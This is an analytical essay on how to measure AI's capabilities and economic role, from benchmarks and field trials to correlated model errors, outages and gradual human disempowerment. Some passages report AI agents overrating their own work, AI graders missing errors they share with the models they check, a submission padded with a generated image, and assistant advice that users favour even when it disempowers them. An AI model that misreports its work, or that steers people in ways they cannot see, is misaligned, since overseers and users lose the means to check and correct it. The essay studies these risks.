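where t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is 50%. If h is 27 hours and β is 0.6, the model succeeds on about 80% of tasks that take a person 5.4 hours.

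In METR's latest results, public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. METR (2026) had put the doubling time for 2019 to 2025 at about seven months, or a little over threefold growth a year.

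The trend in time horizons is more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, some of which are guesses for tasks that nobody finished. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

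Equal proportional increases in task length are not equally hard to achieve, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes as tasks lengthen from 2 minutes to 30. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If anything, this makes the recent gains more impressive than the early ones.

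The larger doubt is about tasks whose results a program can't check. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, too. Developers can train a model on code or mathematics by automatically rewarding correct answers, but they have no such signal for choosing a research direction. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three of four measures of capability but warns that the speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to verify. However, Kinniment and colleagues find that models are also improving on hard-to-score tasks.

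### Tests that use paid work

Two other benchmarks are meant to be closer to ordinary jobs. For GDPval, which OpenAI released in 2025, experienced professionals in 44 occupations wrote tasks from their own work, such as preparing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals then compared the AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which.

The research firm Artificial Analysis runs its own version and rates models against one another on the Elo scale, which chess players use. On the usual form of that scale, if one model's rating is D points higher than another's, the chance that a judge prefers its work is

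1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first at 1866, followed by Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856. The scale sets one version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600, so a judge should prefer Opus 5.5's work to that model's about 82% of the time. Against third-place Kimi K3.1 Pro, a judge should prefer Opus 5.5's work only 51% of the time. These ratings are useful for choosing a model, but a lead over rival models doesn't show that a client would accept the work.

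The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests AI systems on 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis (Epoch AI, *Remote Labor Index*). Together the projects represent over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000, an average of at least 25 hours and nearly $600 each. Human evaluators compare the AI's finished product with the one a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's version at least as good.

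When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the test, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1%, a difference of less than one project. Claude Fable 5's result predates Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the best agents can probably do more now.

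One project was to make a new 3D model of a client's engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier AI models' rings, but the prongs holding the stone still looked unprofessional. Another project was to produce a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen.

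Fakes like this make automated grading risky. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on earlier models. The judge then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9% and Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, while people scored them at 6.3% and 8.3%. It still ranked the models well. An automated grader can therefore show which model is better while greatly overstating how much work any of them can do.

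METR's time horizon is a sensible summary of ability in software, but it has no clear meaning for remote work in general. On the RLI's projects, a model's success doesn't fall as the time a person would need rises. Models still can't do some work that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music, but they finish in minutes some digital art and coding jobs that would take a person hours. People often read METR's chart as a forecast for all office work even so. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how posts that share the chart imply that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers.

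Even a perfect RLI score would leave part of most jobs untested. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on GDPval and the RLI to go along with real usefulness. But they point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so high scores wouldn't mean AI could take over whole professions. A freelance task with a clear brief, for example, doesn't test whether AI can find out what the client wants.

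### From the test to the workplace

Researchers can check benchmarks against field trials, in which people use AI for real work. METR ran the best-known one from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers chose 246 tasks, most an hour or two long, from open-source projects they worked on, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. They took about 20% longer when AI was allowed. They had expected it to save them about a quarter of the time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them a fifth.

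The best models of that spring could already complete hour-long test tasks about half the time, so the benchmark was misleading about how much they would help. One likely reason is that real projects require more than working code. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of METR's paper of the same name, reports that project maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed automated tests.

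The 2025 result is now mainly of historical interest, and repeating the trial has proved difficult. METR (2026) began a larger trial in August 2025 but concluded in February 2026 that its data were unreliable, mainly because many developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. If AI saves five developers 30% of their time and another five 5%, the average saving is 17.5%, but the measured average falls to about 12% if three of the developers who gain most stay away.

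*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 6% speed-up across the new sample, and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to help a lot. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than in early 2025 (quoted in *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*), but it considers its data very weak evidence for how much more.

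In November 2026 METR tried a design that avoids the problem, since nobody has to give up AI. In the pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program that trains a model run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. On the RLI, Opus 4.6 had an automation rate of 4.2% and Fable 5 had 15.8%, though under different set-ups. The automation rate thus rose almost fourfold, while speed on METR's task rose less than twofold. These results are compatible because the two scales measure different things, but anyone who used the RLI figures to forecast productivity would have expected too large a gain.

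*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work and that none met its standard for an employee. The two models in the title had the highest scores on Epoch's capabilities index, which combines many benchmark results.

The largest body of evidence comes from inside OpenAI, whose researchers delegate a lot of work to agents. The company published its figures in *Research acceleration* (2026). The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without anyone stepping in.

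| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These rates are much lower than a 27-hour time horizon would suggest, but they rose quickly in the same months that METR's horizons grew. Part of the rise may come from better choices about what to delegate. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running a trained model). If a team delegated only these two kinds of task, and the checks grew from 20% to 50% of the total, its overall success rate would rise from 36% to 52% without any improvement in the agents.

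Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such data to argue that benchmark trends are badly misleading. For the same models at an 80% success rate, time horizons estimated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. However, the benchmark horizons were extrapolated from Epoch's index, not measured directly by METR. Naam also discusses the objection that real work includes requests nobody could complete as written. If 15% of tasks are like that, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. The gap is probably real, but a factor of 33 overstates how much weaker the models are on real work.

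AI systems sometimes do better in real use than in tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better in Anthropic's usage records, where people chose its tasks and corrected it, than in METR's tests. OpenAI, by contrast, counted only tasks that agents finished alone. Much of the difference between test results and real use therefore depends on how much help the AI gets.

### Why use lags behind ability

Suppose an AI system can do a task well. Its employer still has to find it cheaper than a person, and then has to be allowed and organised to use it. A simple model multiplies these conditions:

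activity share = ability × price × permission

Ability is the share of tasks AI can do. Price is the share of those tasks for which AI costs less than a person. Permission is the share of the remaining tasks for which law, customers and the firm's organisation let AI do the work. The values in the table are invented for illustration.

| Case | Ability | Price | Permission | Activity share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
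| Starting point | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 14% |
| AI can do more tasks | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 16% |
| AI can do every task | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 18% |
| Firms and rules adapt, AI stays the same | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.75 | 42% |
| AI can do more and also earns more trust | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 32% |

Raising ability from 0.8 to 0.9 halves the number of tasks AI can't do. That is a big advance on a benchmark, but it raises the activity share by only about two points. The share triples if permission rises from 0.25 to 0.75, even if ability stays the same.

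The last row matters because the factors are not independent. A more reliable system needs less checking, which makes it cheaper, and its record may persuade a regulator or a cautious manager to allow more. The link between reliability and price is fairly simple. Suppose a person can do a task at cost H, an AI attempt costs a, checking it costs v, and the AI succeeds with probability s. If the checker catches every failure and a person then redoes the task, using AI costs a + v + (1 − s) × H on average. That is less than H when

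s > (a + v) / H

If a task costs $100 by hand and $5 with AI, and a programmer can check the result for $10 by running tests, AI is worth using once it succeeds more than 15% of the time. If a lawyer has to spend $70 checking the result against the sources, AI needs a success rate above 75%. An agent that succeeds half the time therefore saves money on the first task and loses money on the second. This difference in checking costs may explain much of why AI's share of code is so much higher than its share of most other work. Errors that the checker misses raise the required success rate further, especially in medicine or law.

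Activity shares can rise quickly where there are few obstacles to using AI. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of AI research and development work at Anthropic in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude supplied some of the ratings behind the figure. Even so, the share rose faster than most benchmark scores do. Anthropic's staff know the models well, can reorganise their own work and don't need anyone's approval to use the models for it.

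AI companies are also willing to spend unusually large amounts on agents. OpenAI valued its median researcher's use of agents in October at $2,400 a day, based on the list prices that outside customers pay. Over 250 working days, that would come to $600,000 per researcher. Few hospitals or law firms would consider spending that much per employee.

### Electricity, and the argument over speed

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case that AI will spread slowly. They distinguish between the invention of new AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption, in which people and organisations change how they work. Methods can improve within months, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to take decades because firms, professions and laws change slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

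One example is a commercial tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. That predicts sepsis very well in old records, but a doctor who has prescribed antibiotics doesn't need the warning. Hospitals that discover such faults have good reason to adopt the next tool slowly, even if it scores well on tests.

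Electrification is the usual historical comparison. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, traces how long American factories took to benefit from electric power. Thomas Edison's company opened its first power station in New York in 1882. In 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery, and their share took roughly two more decades to reach half. Many factories at first replaced their steam engine with one large motor and kept the old system of shafts and belts. The big productivity gains came after owners gave each machine its own motor, which let them build single-storey factories and arrange machines in the order of the work.

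An engineer who tested electric motors in 1900 would have learned little about how productive factories were that year, but would have learned more about where manufacturing was heading than from the 5% figure.

People who expect rapid change reply that AI, unlike an electric motor, can help with its own adoption. A coding agent can write the software that connects it to a firm's records, and a very capable one might also plan how to reorganise the firm around it. They also argue that AI could become far more capable without wide adoption, because only a few companies need to use it for AI research.

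In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) rely on a METR assessment of Anthropic. They report that METR estimates Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guesses that AI is responsible for around 80% of the acceleration. Unless companies deliberately slow down, they now expect that 2027 will probably bring an AI system so good at research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI. METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI).

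The evidence for this is serious but incomplete. METR's assessment was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of what METR found most informative. The public estimate also uses benchmark scores to measure progress, so it can't show whether benchmarks measure progress well. OpenAI is more cautious about its own figures. In an earlier report on research acceleration, from September 2026, it expected overall progress to lag behind its measures of code written and experiments run, because research has many potential bottlenecks.

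Both sides could be right for several years, since AI companies could automate most of their research while hospitals are still testing software from 2025. They disagree about whether much better AI would remove the obstacles to its own adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strongest for obstacles that exist for good reasons, such as clinical trials or a client's right to a human lawyer, because better AI alone can't remove them. Their case is weaker for obstacles such as old software and a shortage of people who know how to connect it, because coding agents are good at solving those problems.

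### When agents work in groups

Most benchmark scores describe one model working alone, whereas a firm may use several agents that check or depend on one another. The Center for AI Safety tried one such arrangement on the RLI. It had noticed that agents overrate their own work, so it added a second agent as a critic, which opens the files, takes screenshots and compares the result with the client's brief. The first agent then revises its work until the critic accepts it or the money runs out. The Center reports that this improves results but gives no separate figure for the gain.

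A small calculation shows how much difference a critic could make. Suppose an agent produces acceptable work 60% of the time. The critic rejects 70% of the bad work and, by mistake, 10% of the good work, and the agent gets one more try after a rejection. The chance of acceptable work is then

0.6 × 0.9 + (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.7) × 0.6 ≈ 0.74

If the critic catches only 20% of the bad work, the result is 62%, and the second agent adds very little. The Center's experience with automated grading suggests this could easily happen. A critic that can't operate 3D software properly will miss the same faults as the agent that made the model.

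Groups can also do worse than their members. If five agents each complete one stage of a job with 95% reliability and nobody checks the work between stages, the whole job succeeds only 77% of the time.

Researchers can set up a group and test it with a benchmark, as in the RLI. But they can't recreate the thousands of links between agents, programs and people in a real economy, and some failures, such as the flash crash of 2010, arise only there.

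### Comparing the two directly

The case for activity shares is that they reflect how well AI works within a business, which no test of a single model fully covers. When firms keep paying for AI to do a job, the price is acceptable, the software fits with the rest of the business, and failures are rare or minor enough to tolerate. An activity share also sets a minimum for ability, because AI that does 14% of some kind of work to an acceptable standard must be able to do at least that much of it.

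However, the share sets no useful upper limit on competence. In the illustration above, AI was able to do 80% of the tasks but did only 14%, and an AI able to do all of them might also do only 14%. The share can also change for reasons unrelated to competence. The software company in the earlier study doubled its pull requests partly because its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to do so.

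Benchmarks isolate changes in the AI itself better than activity shares do, because researchers can give last year's model and this year's the same tasks. In practice, researchers often change other things too. For example, the Center for AI Safety gave Fable 5 a budget of $150 per project on the RLI, instead of the default $50, because the model costs more to run. But readers can see the difference in budgets and allow for it, while they can rarely do the same for the causes of a change in adoption.

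Benchmarks also provide evidence earlier than activity shares do. A laboratory can test a model before releasing it, while a change in adoption becomes visible only after many firms have bought the product and answered a survey. In a slow-failure scenario, high scores on realistic tests show that firms could soon hand over a function to AI, and activity shares show whether they have begun to.

Activity shares are not generally a better measure of competence than benchmarks. They track competence well where AI is already cheap and people are free to use it, as in coding at AI companies, because the main limit on use there is AI's ability. In a hospital or a court, a low share mostly reflects rules, habits and the effort of checking AI's work, so it would stay low for some time even if the models became excellent.

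For the same reason, a low share is poor evidence that AI will remain marginal. If AI can already do much more than firms let it do, a new law, a better product or a change in managers' confidence could raise its share quickly. In the example with invented numbers, such a change raises the share from 14% to 42% without changing any benchmark score.

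## What do activity shares leave out, and what could be measured as well?

AI systems could handle 40% of economic activity in each of two countries. In the first, AI does part of the work in most fields, such as drafting, design and customer support. Firms use four unrelated model families and keep enough trained staff to take over for a while. In the second, AI runs payments, electricity and logistics. All of it depends on one model family, and none of the remaining staff could do the work themselves.

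Suppose a faulty update disables one model family for a week. The first country loses about 10% of its activity, and staff make up part of the loss. The second loses the full 40% and then much of the rest, because shops can't take payments and factories have no power. The activity share is the same in both countries, so it doesn't reflect this difference.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Four model families protect the first country only if they fail separately. Their developers' computers may well fail separately, but the models can still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, where random choice would give 33%, and 42% of the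 time on the second, where it would give 13%. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they had different developers and designs. A firm that buys the two best models may therefore get less protection than it expects.

Models can give the same wrong answer because it is especially plausible. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this by estimating how likely other models were to make the same mistake on each question. They still found more shared errors across 38 models than chance would produce.

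A standard formula shows how much protection correlated models give when people average their forecasts:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

Here N is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) estimates ρ at 0.68 for agents that run on the same model, so ten of them are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. In a simulated market, ten such agents were right 67.6% of the time, no better than one agent alone, which was right 70.2% of the time. If ρ were 0.5 among the first country's four model families, the four would be equivalent to 1.6 independent families.

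Not every published correlation is a suitable value for ρ, though. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The paper defines error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which raises the correlation almost automatically. Two forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors by this definition, however different their reasoning.

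Shared errors also weaken the checks that firms put on AI. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked wrong answers as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. This is a reason for caution about companies that let AI review AI-written code. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes a design in which 21 agents each build an investment portfolio by a different method. If they all run on one model, the apparent variety could be "a single hidden bet". The design is partly protected because the agents call conventional calculation methods that don't depend on the model.

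### Worse decisions without any breakdown

Dependence on one system can do harm even when the system doesn't fail. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove this in a model where two firms each hire one person. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own staff or with software that both firms can buy. The firms hire in random order, each taking the applicant it ranks highest among those still available.

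A small example shows how the result can arise. Suppose there are three applicants, one of them excellent. A firm's own staff rank her first 60% of the time, and the software ranks her first 70% of the time. Otherwise the order is random. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring her.

| The firm uses | Other firm uses its own staff | Other firm uses the software |
|---|---|---|
| Its own staff | 44% | 40.5% |
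| The software | 50.5% | 42.5% |

Each firm does better with the software, whatever the other firm does. But if both buy it, each has a 42.5% chance of hiring her, compared with 44% if both use their own staff. The chance that either firm hires her falls from 88% to 85%. This is because a second firm with its own staff judges the candidates afresh and may notice someone the first overlooked, while a second firm with the same software gets the next name on the same list.

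The loss in this example is small, and it may be small more generally. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. It leaves open how much harm monoculture does in other models of the problem.

Individual applicants can still suffer. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% who would have got none if the firms had ranked people at random. The 20% figure measures agreement more than error, since 20 perfect rankings would all pick the same quarter and exclude the other 75%. But because the models tend to agree, an applicant whom one model underrates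 can't count on a better result from the next.

### Skills that people stop using

The best-known evidence that AI erodes skill comes from Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. After its introduction, the date of the examination determined whether the software was on. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before the software was introduced, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI in the three months after.

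A fall of a fifth would be serious, but the study's design can't establish that AI caused it. The patients before and after were different, and adjusting for age and sex removes only some of the differences. Poland also suspended a screening programme at the start of 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations studied rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Even with the software on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, below the original 28.4%. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that AI partly made up for a loss of ability, but a change in patients or workload could also have lowered both later figures.

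Three months is a short time to lose a skill practised for decades. Rogelberg (2025) reports that Romańczyk was surprised by the result and attributed it partly to overreliance. If the doctors had only become less attentive, they might recover within days of losing the software, but someone who never learned the skill could not.

A newer trial, reported by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used similar software. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before and 27.2% after, a difference that could easily be chance. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the software, but showed no lasting gain or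 loss once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between the doctors' patients.

This trial deserves somewhat more weight because it was planned in advance and included a period after the software was removed. But it had no comparison group, and the software didn't improve the experienced doctors' results, so they may never have relied on it. The two studies leave the size of the effect very uncertain, even for one procedure. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study.

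Workers can also learn from AI. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, cites research on customer-support workers who kept their faster pace when their AI assistant went down, apparently because they had learned better routines from it.

A country can lose a skill even if no individual forgets anything. If firms stop hiring beginners because AI does the simple work, experienced people keep their ability until they retire, and nobody replaces them. Tests of current staff would not detect this loss until quite late, so it is important to also record the number of people in training.

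### AI use that nobody records

An activity share can only include the AI use that someone counts. If a company downloads an open model and runs it on its own computers, no AI provider has a record of what the model does. The company pays for electricity and hardware, but those bills don't show what work the model did. AI companies' internal systems are almost as hard to see. Outsiders know roughly how much of Anthropic's code AI writes because the company chose to publish figures or had to describe its business to investors.

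Advice is even harder to count. Anthropic examined 1.5 million Claude conversations for ways the assistant might distort people's beliefs, values or actions. In one of its examples, someone asks whether their partner is manipulative, and Claude drafts a confrontational message that the person sends unchanged. If the couple then separated, no statistic would link that decision to AI.

People may not object to such influence at the time. *Who's in Charge?*, the paper on these conversations, found that users gave higher approval ratings to interactions with more potential to disempower them. Customer satisfaction would therefore be a poor substitute for the missing data, and training models to please users might make the problem worse.

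### Culture and the state

People could lose influence in ways that have little to do with how much work AI does. A ministry might pay a few dollars for AI to draft a law that governs an entire industry. The payment would be too small to notice in GDP, and the drafting would be a tiny fraction of the ministry's work.

Activity shares also leave out culture. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that people get from culture the values they use to govern the economy and the state, so distorted culture leads to distorted politics and then to bad economic rules. It calls culture the entry point of this process. That claim goes further than the evidence, which is mostly about the effects of social media algorithms. Influence can just as well begin with money or with a government's need for cheap labour. But if even part of the argument is right, an index of economic activity would miss an important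 early stage of the process.

Counting cultural products helps only a little. *Gradual Disempowerment Monthly Roundup #2* reported that at least six AI or AI-assisted artists had entered the Billboard charts within two months, and that one had won a multi-million-dollar deal. People still wrote the lyrics for the biggest successes. A chart position shows that many people heard a song, but not how much of it a machine composed or whether it changed what anyone valued.

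### Concentration in critical functions

The difference between the two imagined countries suggests an obvious addition, a measure of how far each critical function depends on a few suppliers. Economists already use the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) for market concentration:

HHI = Σ sᵢ²

where sᵢ is supplier i's share of the market and Σ adds up the results for all suppliers. Four equal suppliers give 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, and a single supplier gives 1. Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026), in *The Agentic Economy*, use this index among their measures of the transition to an economy in which people share economic action with AI agents and robots.

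For AI, a concentration index would have to cover each function separately. Suppose ten suppliers each run one of ten equally large sectors. The national index is only 0.1, but the index within each sector, such as payments or electricity, is 1, so the failure of one supplier could stop a whole sector. The index also needs to count both models and companies. A bank that buys from three software firms may still depend on a single model if all three resell it.

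Banks and power companies know their direct suppliers, and regulators could require those suppliers to disclose which models they use. Tieman and Markou's work suggests a partial check. They measured how well a file-compression program could use patterns shared by two models' answers, after removing the effect of which characters each model used most. Relative to chance, the pairs of models least similar by this measure shared 48% fewer errors than the most similar pairs.

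This measure could help a regulator notice when supposedly different products behave alike, but it is too weak to predict confidently whether two particular models will fail together. A supplier could also manipulate it. The measure depends on a product's instructions as well as the model inside it, so telling one copy of a model to write in an unusual style might make it look different without changing its mistakes. Regulators would still need access to contracts and technical records.

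### Drills in which people take over

A company could also switch off an AI system for a day and record how much of the work its staff can do without it. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) make a similar recommendation in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report from the research organisation RAND. They recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, and that they keep the expertise and institutions needed to do so.

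*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a small version of such a drill, in which ten frequent users in South Korea, some of them students, gave up language models for four working days. They put off some tasks, abandoned others and accepted lower standards in others. One developer described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug". Some participants also said they understood their work better and felt more ownership of it. The study recorded experiences instead of output, so it doesn't show how much work people could have sustained. One participant said she would not have joined if she had had a coding assignment that week, which suggests that voluntary drills will tend to miss the work that depends most on AI.

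A useful drill would measure both the loss and the time to recover. Suppose an AI system at a payments company investigates 10,000 suspicious transfers a day, and staff can manage 4,000. After three days without AI, 18,000 transfers are waiting. If the system can then handle 2,000 a day beyond the normal load, clearing the backlog takes another nine days. A three-day failure would barely change an annual activity share, although some customers would have waited well over a week for their money.

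Managers could make the results look better by holding the drill on a quiet day, calling in their best staff or secretly using a second AI system. A regulator could choose the date and the staff at random, but it could not safely cut off a power grid's control software without warning, so some drills would have to use a simulator, as pilots do. Even an excellent result shows only that people could take over, not whether anyone would have the authority and the nerve to order it and accept slower service.

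### What service outages reveal

Outages provide a similar test, and companies can't schedule them. Wu collected 5,868 incidents at 30 providers in 2025 and 2026 for AIDA, a public register of AI outages, and compared them with activity on Ethereum, a blockchain where programs compete for small trading profits. On the day of an eight-hour disruption, about a third fewer accounts than normal released new trading programs. The number recovered by the third day. Programs already running kept trading at their usual rate.

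The explanation is mostly technical. Ethereum adds a new block of transactions every twelve seconds, and the programs that win trades react within milliseconds, while a request to a large language model can take several seconds. Developers use AI to write the programs, which then run without it. Counting every trade by an AI-written program as AI activity could therefore produce a very high share for a market that would keep running through an AI outage. A long outage would eventually hurt the market, since developers need to update the programs, but they would have time to find another tool.

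Earlier evidence suggests some dependence on AI elsewhere. SMU, a university in Singapore, reports that US share trading fell significantly during eight ChatGPT outages in 2023, which lasted about two hours on average. *Beyond Code* (2025) examined a longer interruption, Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023. It compared developers there with those in similar countries and concluded that access to ChatGPT raised productivity by 6.4%. It also discusses another study of the ban, which found no significant overall effect over a shorter period. Both results predate today's coding agents, so they probably understate how much programmers now depend on AI.

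Data on outages already exist, but they mostly show what happens over hours or days. People who can postpone work for a day, as the Ethereum developers apparently did, may not be able to manage without AI for a month. The ledger also doesn't show which AI service a developer uses, or who switched to a rival during the outage. AIDA relies heavily on the providers' own status pages, and a company could describe a serious failure as slow service or not report it. Independent researchers should therefore also send regular test requests and record when they fail.

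### Effects that pass between sectors

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how changes in one part of society affect another. The simplest version would be a map of which critical services stop when another fails, and how soon. Regulators could build it from joint drills, since each firm usually knows its own suppliers but not its suppliers' suppliers. Markets need particular attention because losses can spread between them within minutes, as they did in the flash crash of 2010.

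Political effects are slower and harder to attribute. *Gradual Disempowerment Monthly Roundup* describes how the AI industry has begun to turn its wealth into political influence. Its author had expected the typical example to be AI systems working as lobbyists, but found that people were already doing the job for their own reasons. Researchers could compare AI companies' revenue with their declared political spending and with whether the bills they oppose pass. Companies can hide some of the spending by paying through trade associations, and a bill may fail for many other reasons. A close link would be evidence that economic power was becoming political power, but it would not show that people in general were losing influence to machines.

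### Existing dashboards and a way to count votes

Several projects already combine indicators. *Tracking AI Influence*, a public website, collects related news and measures of AI's influence over economic, cultural and social systems. This scope is right for the problem, and wider than that of Stanford's monthly tracker, which tracks signs of economic transformation. But we also need to measure whether people could reverse AI's influence. Gondauri and Batiashvili combine public data on AI investment, adoption, industrial robots and data-centre electricity, and say that these don't measure delegation to AI agents. There are no consistent worldwide data on the tasks people delegate, what errors cost, or how often people override AI.

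Moon and Boudreaux offer the most precise proposal for measuring power over decisions, which is to find the smallest groups that can settle an outcome and see who belongs to them. Suppose a bank's five-member committee approves loans by majority, so any three members can decide, and the bank replaces the members one at a time with AI systems.

| AI members | AI's share of votes | Deciding trios with only people | Deciding trios with only AI |
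|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 20% | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 40% | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 60% | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 80% | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 100% | 0 | 10 |

AI's share of votes rises by 20 points with each replacement, but the third matters most because it shifts the majority from the people to the AI members. The AI members can then decide without any human votes if they agree.

The method works well where the rules are explicit, as in a committee or a parliament. Most economic decisions have no such rules, and formal votes can mislead. An AI system with no vote could choose which applications reach the committee, which Moon and Boudreaux call agenda control, so a bank could keep five people on the committee and still leave them little to decide. Counting votes is therefore not enough without also testing whether the members really examine what they approve.

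### No known point of no return

Nobody has established a threshold beyond which the loss of human influence becomes irreversible. In June 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* was still calling for a formal framework to define gradual disempowerment clearly, even for military AI alone. Moon and Boudreaux identify an end state in their model, in which a single smallest group can settle every choice. But that group could be one human dictator, and the model doesn't show how close a real society could come to that state and still recover.

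An activity share would probably be the wrong kind of threshold anyway. Sienicki and Sienicki count a loss of influence as permanent only once people have no realistic way to recover it. People in the first imagined country might still be able to recover their influence with AI doing 70% of the work, while people in the second might already be unable to at 40%.

Governments can still set limits without knowing where the point of no return lies. Moon and Boudreaux recommend minimum levels of human participation in areas such as democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure. A regulator might also require a payments company to show each year that its staff could keep essential transfers going for a week without AI. The regulator would choose the length of time by judging how much risk is acceptable, and could extend it if drills or outages showed that recovery takes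 longer.
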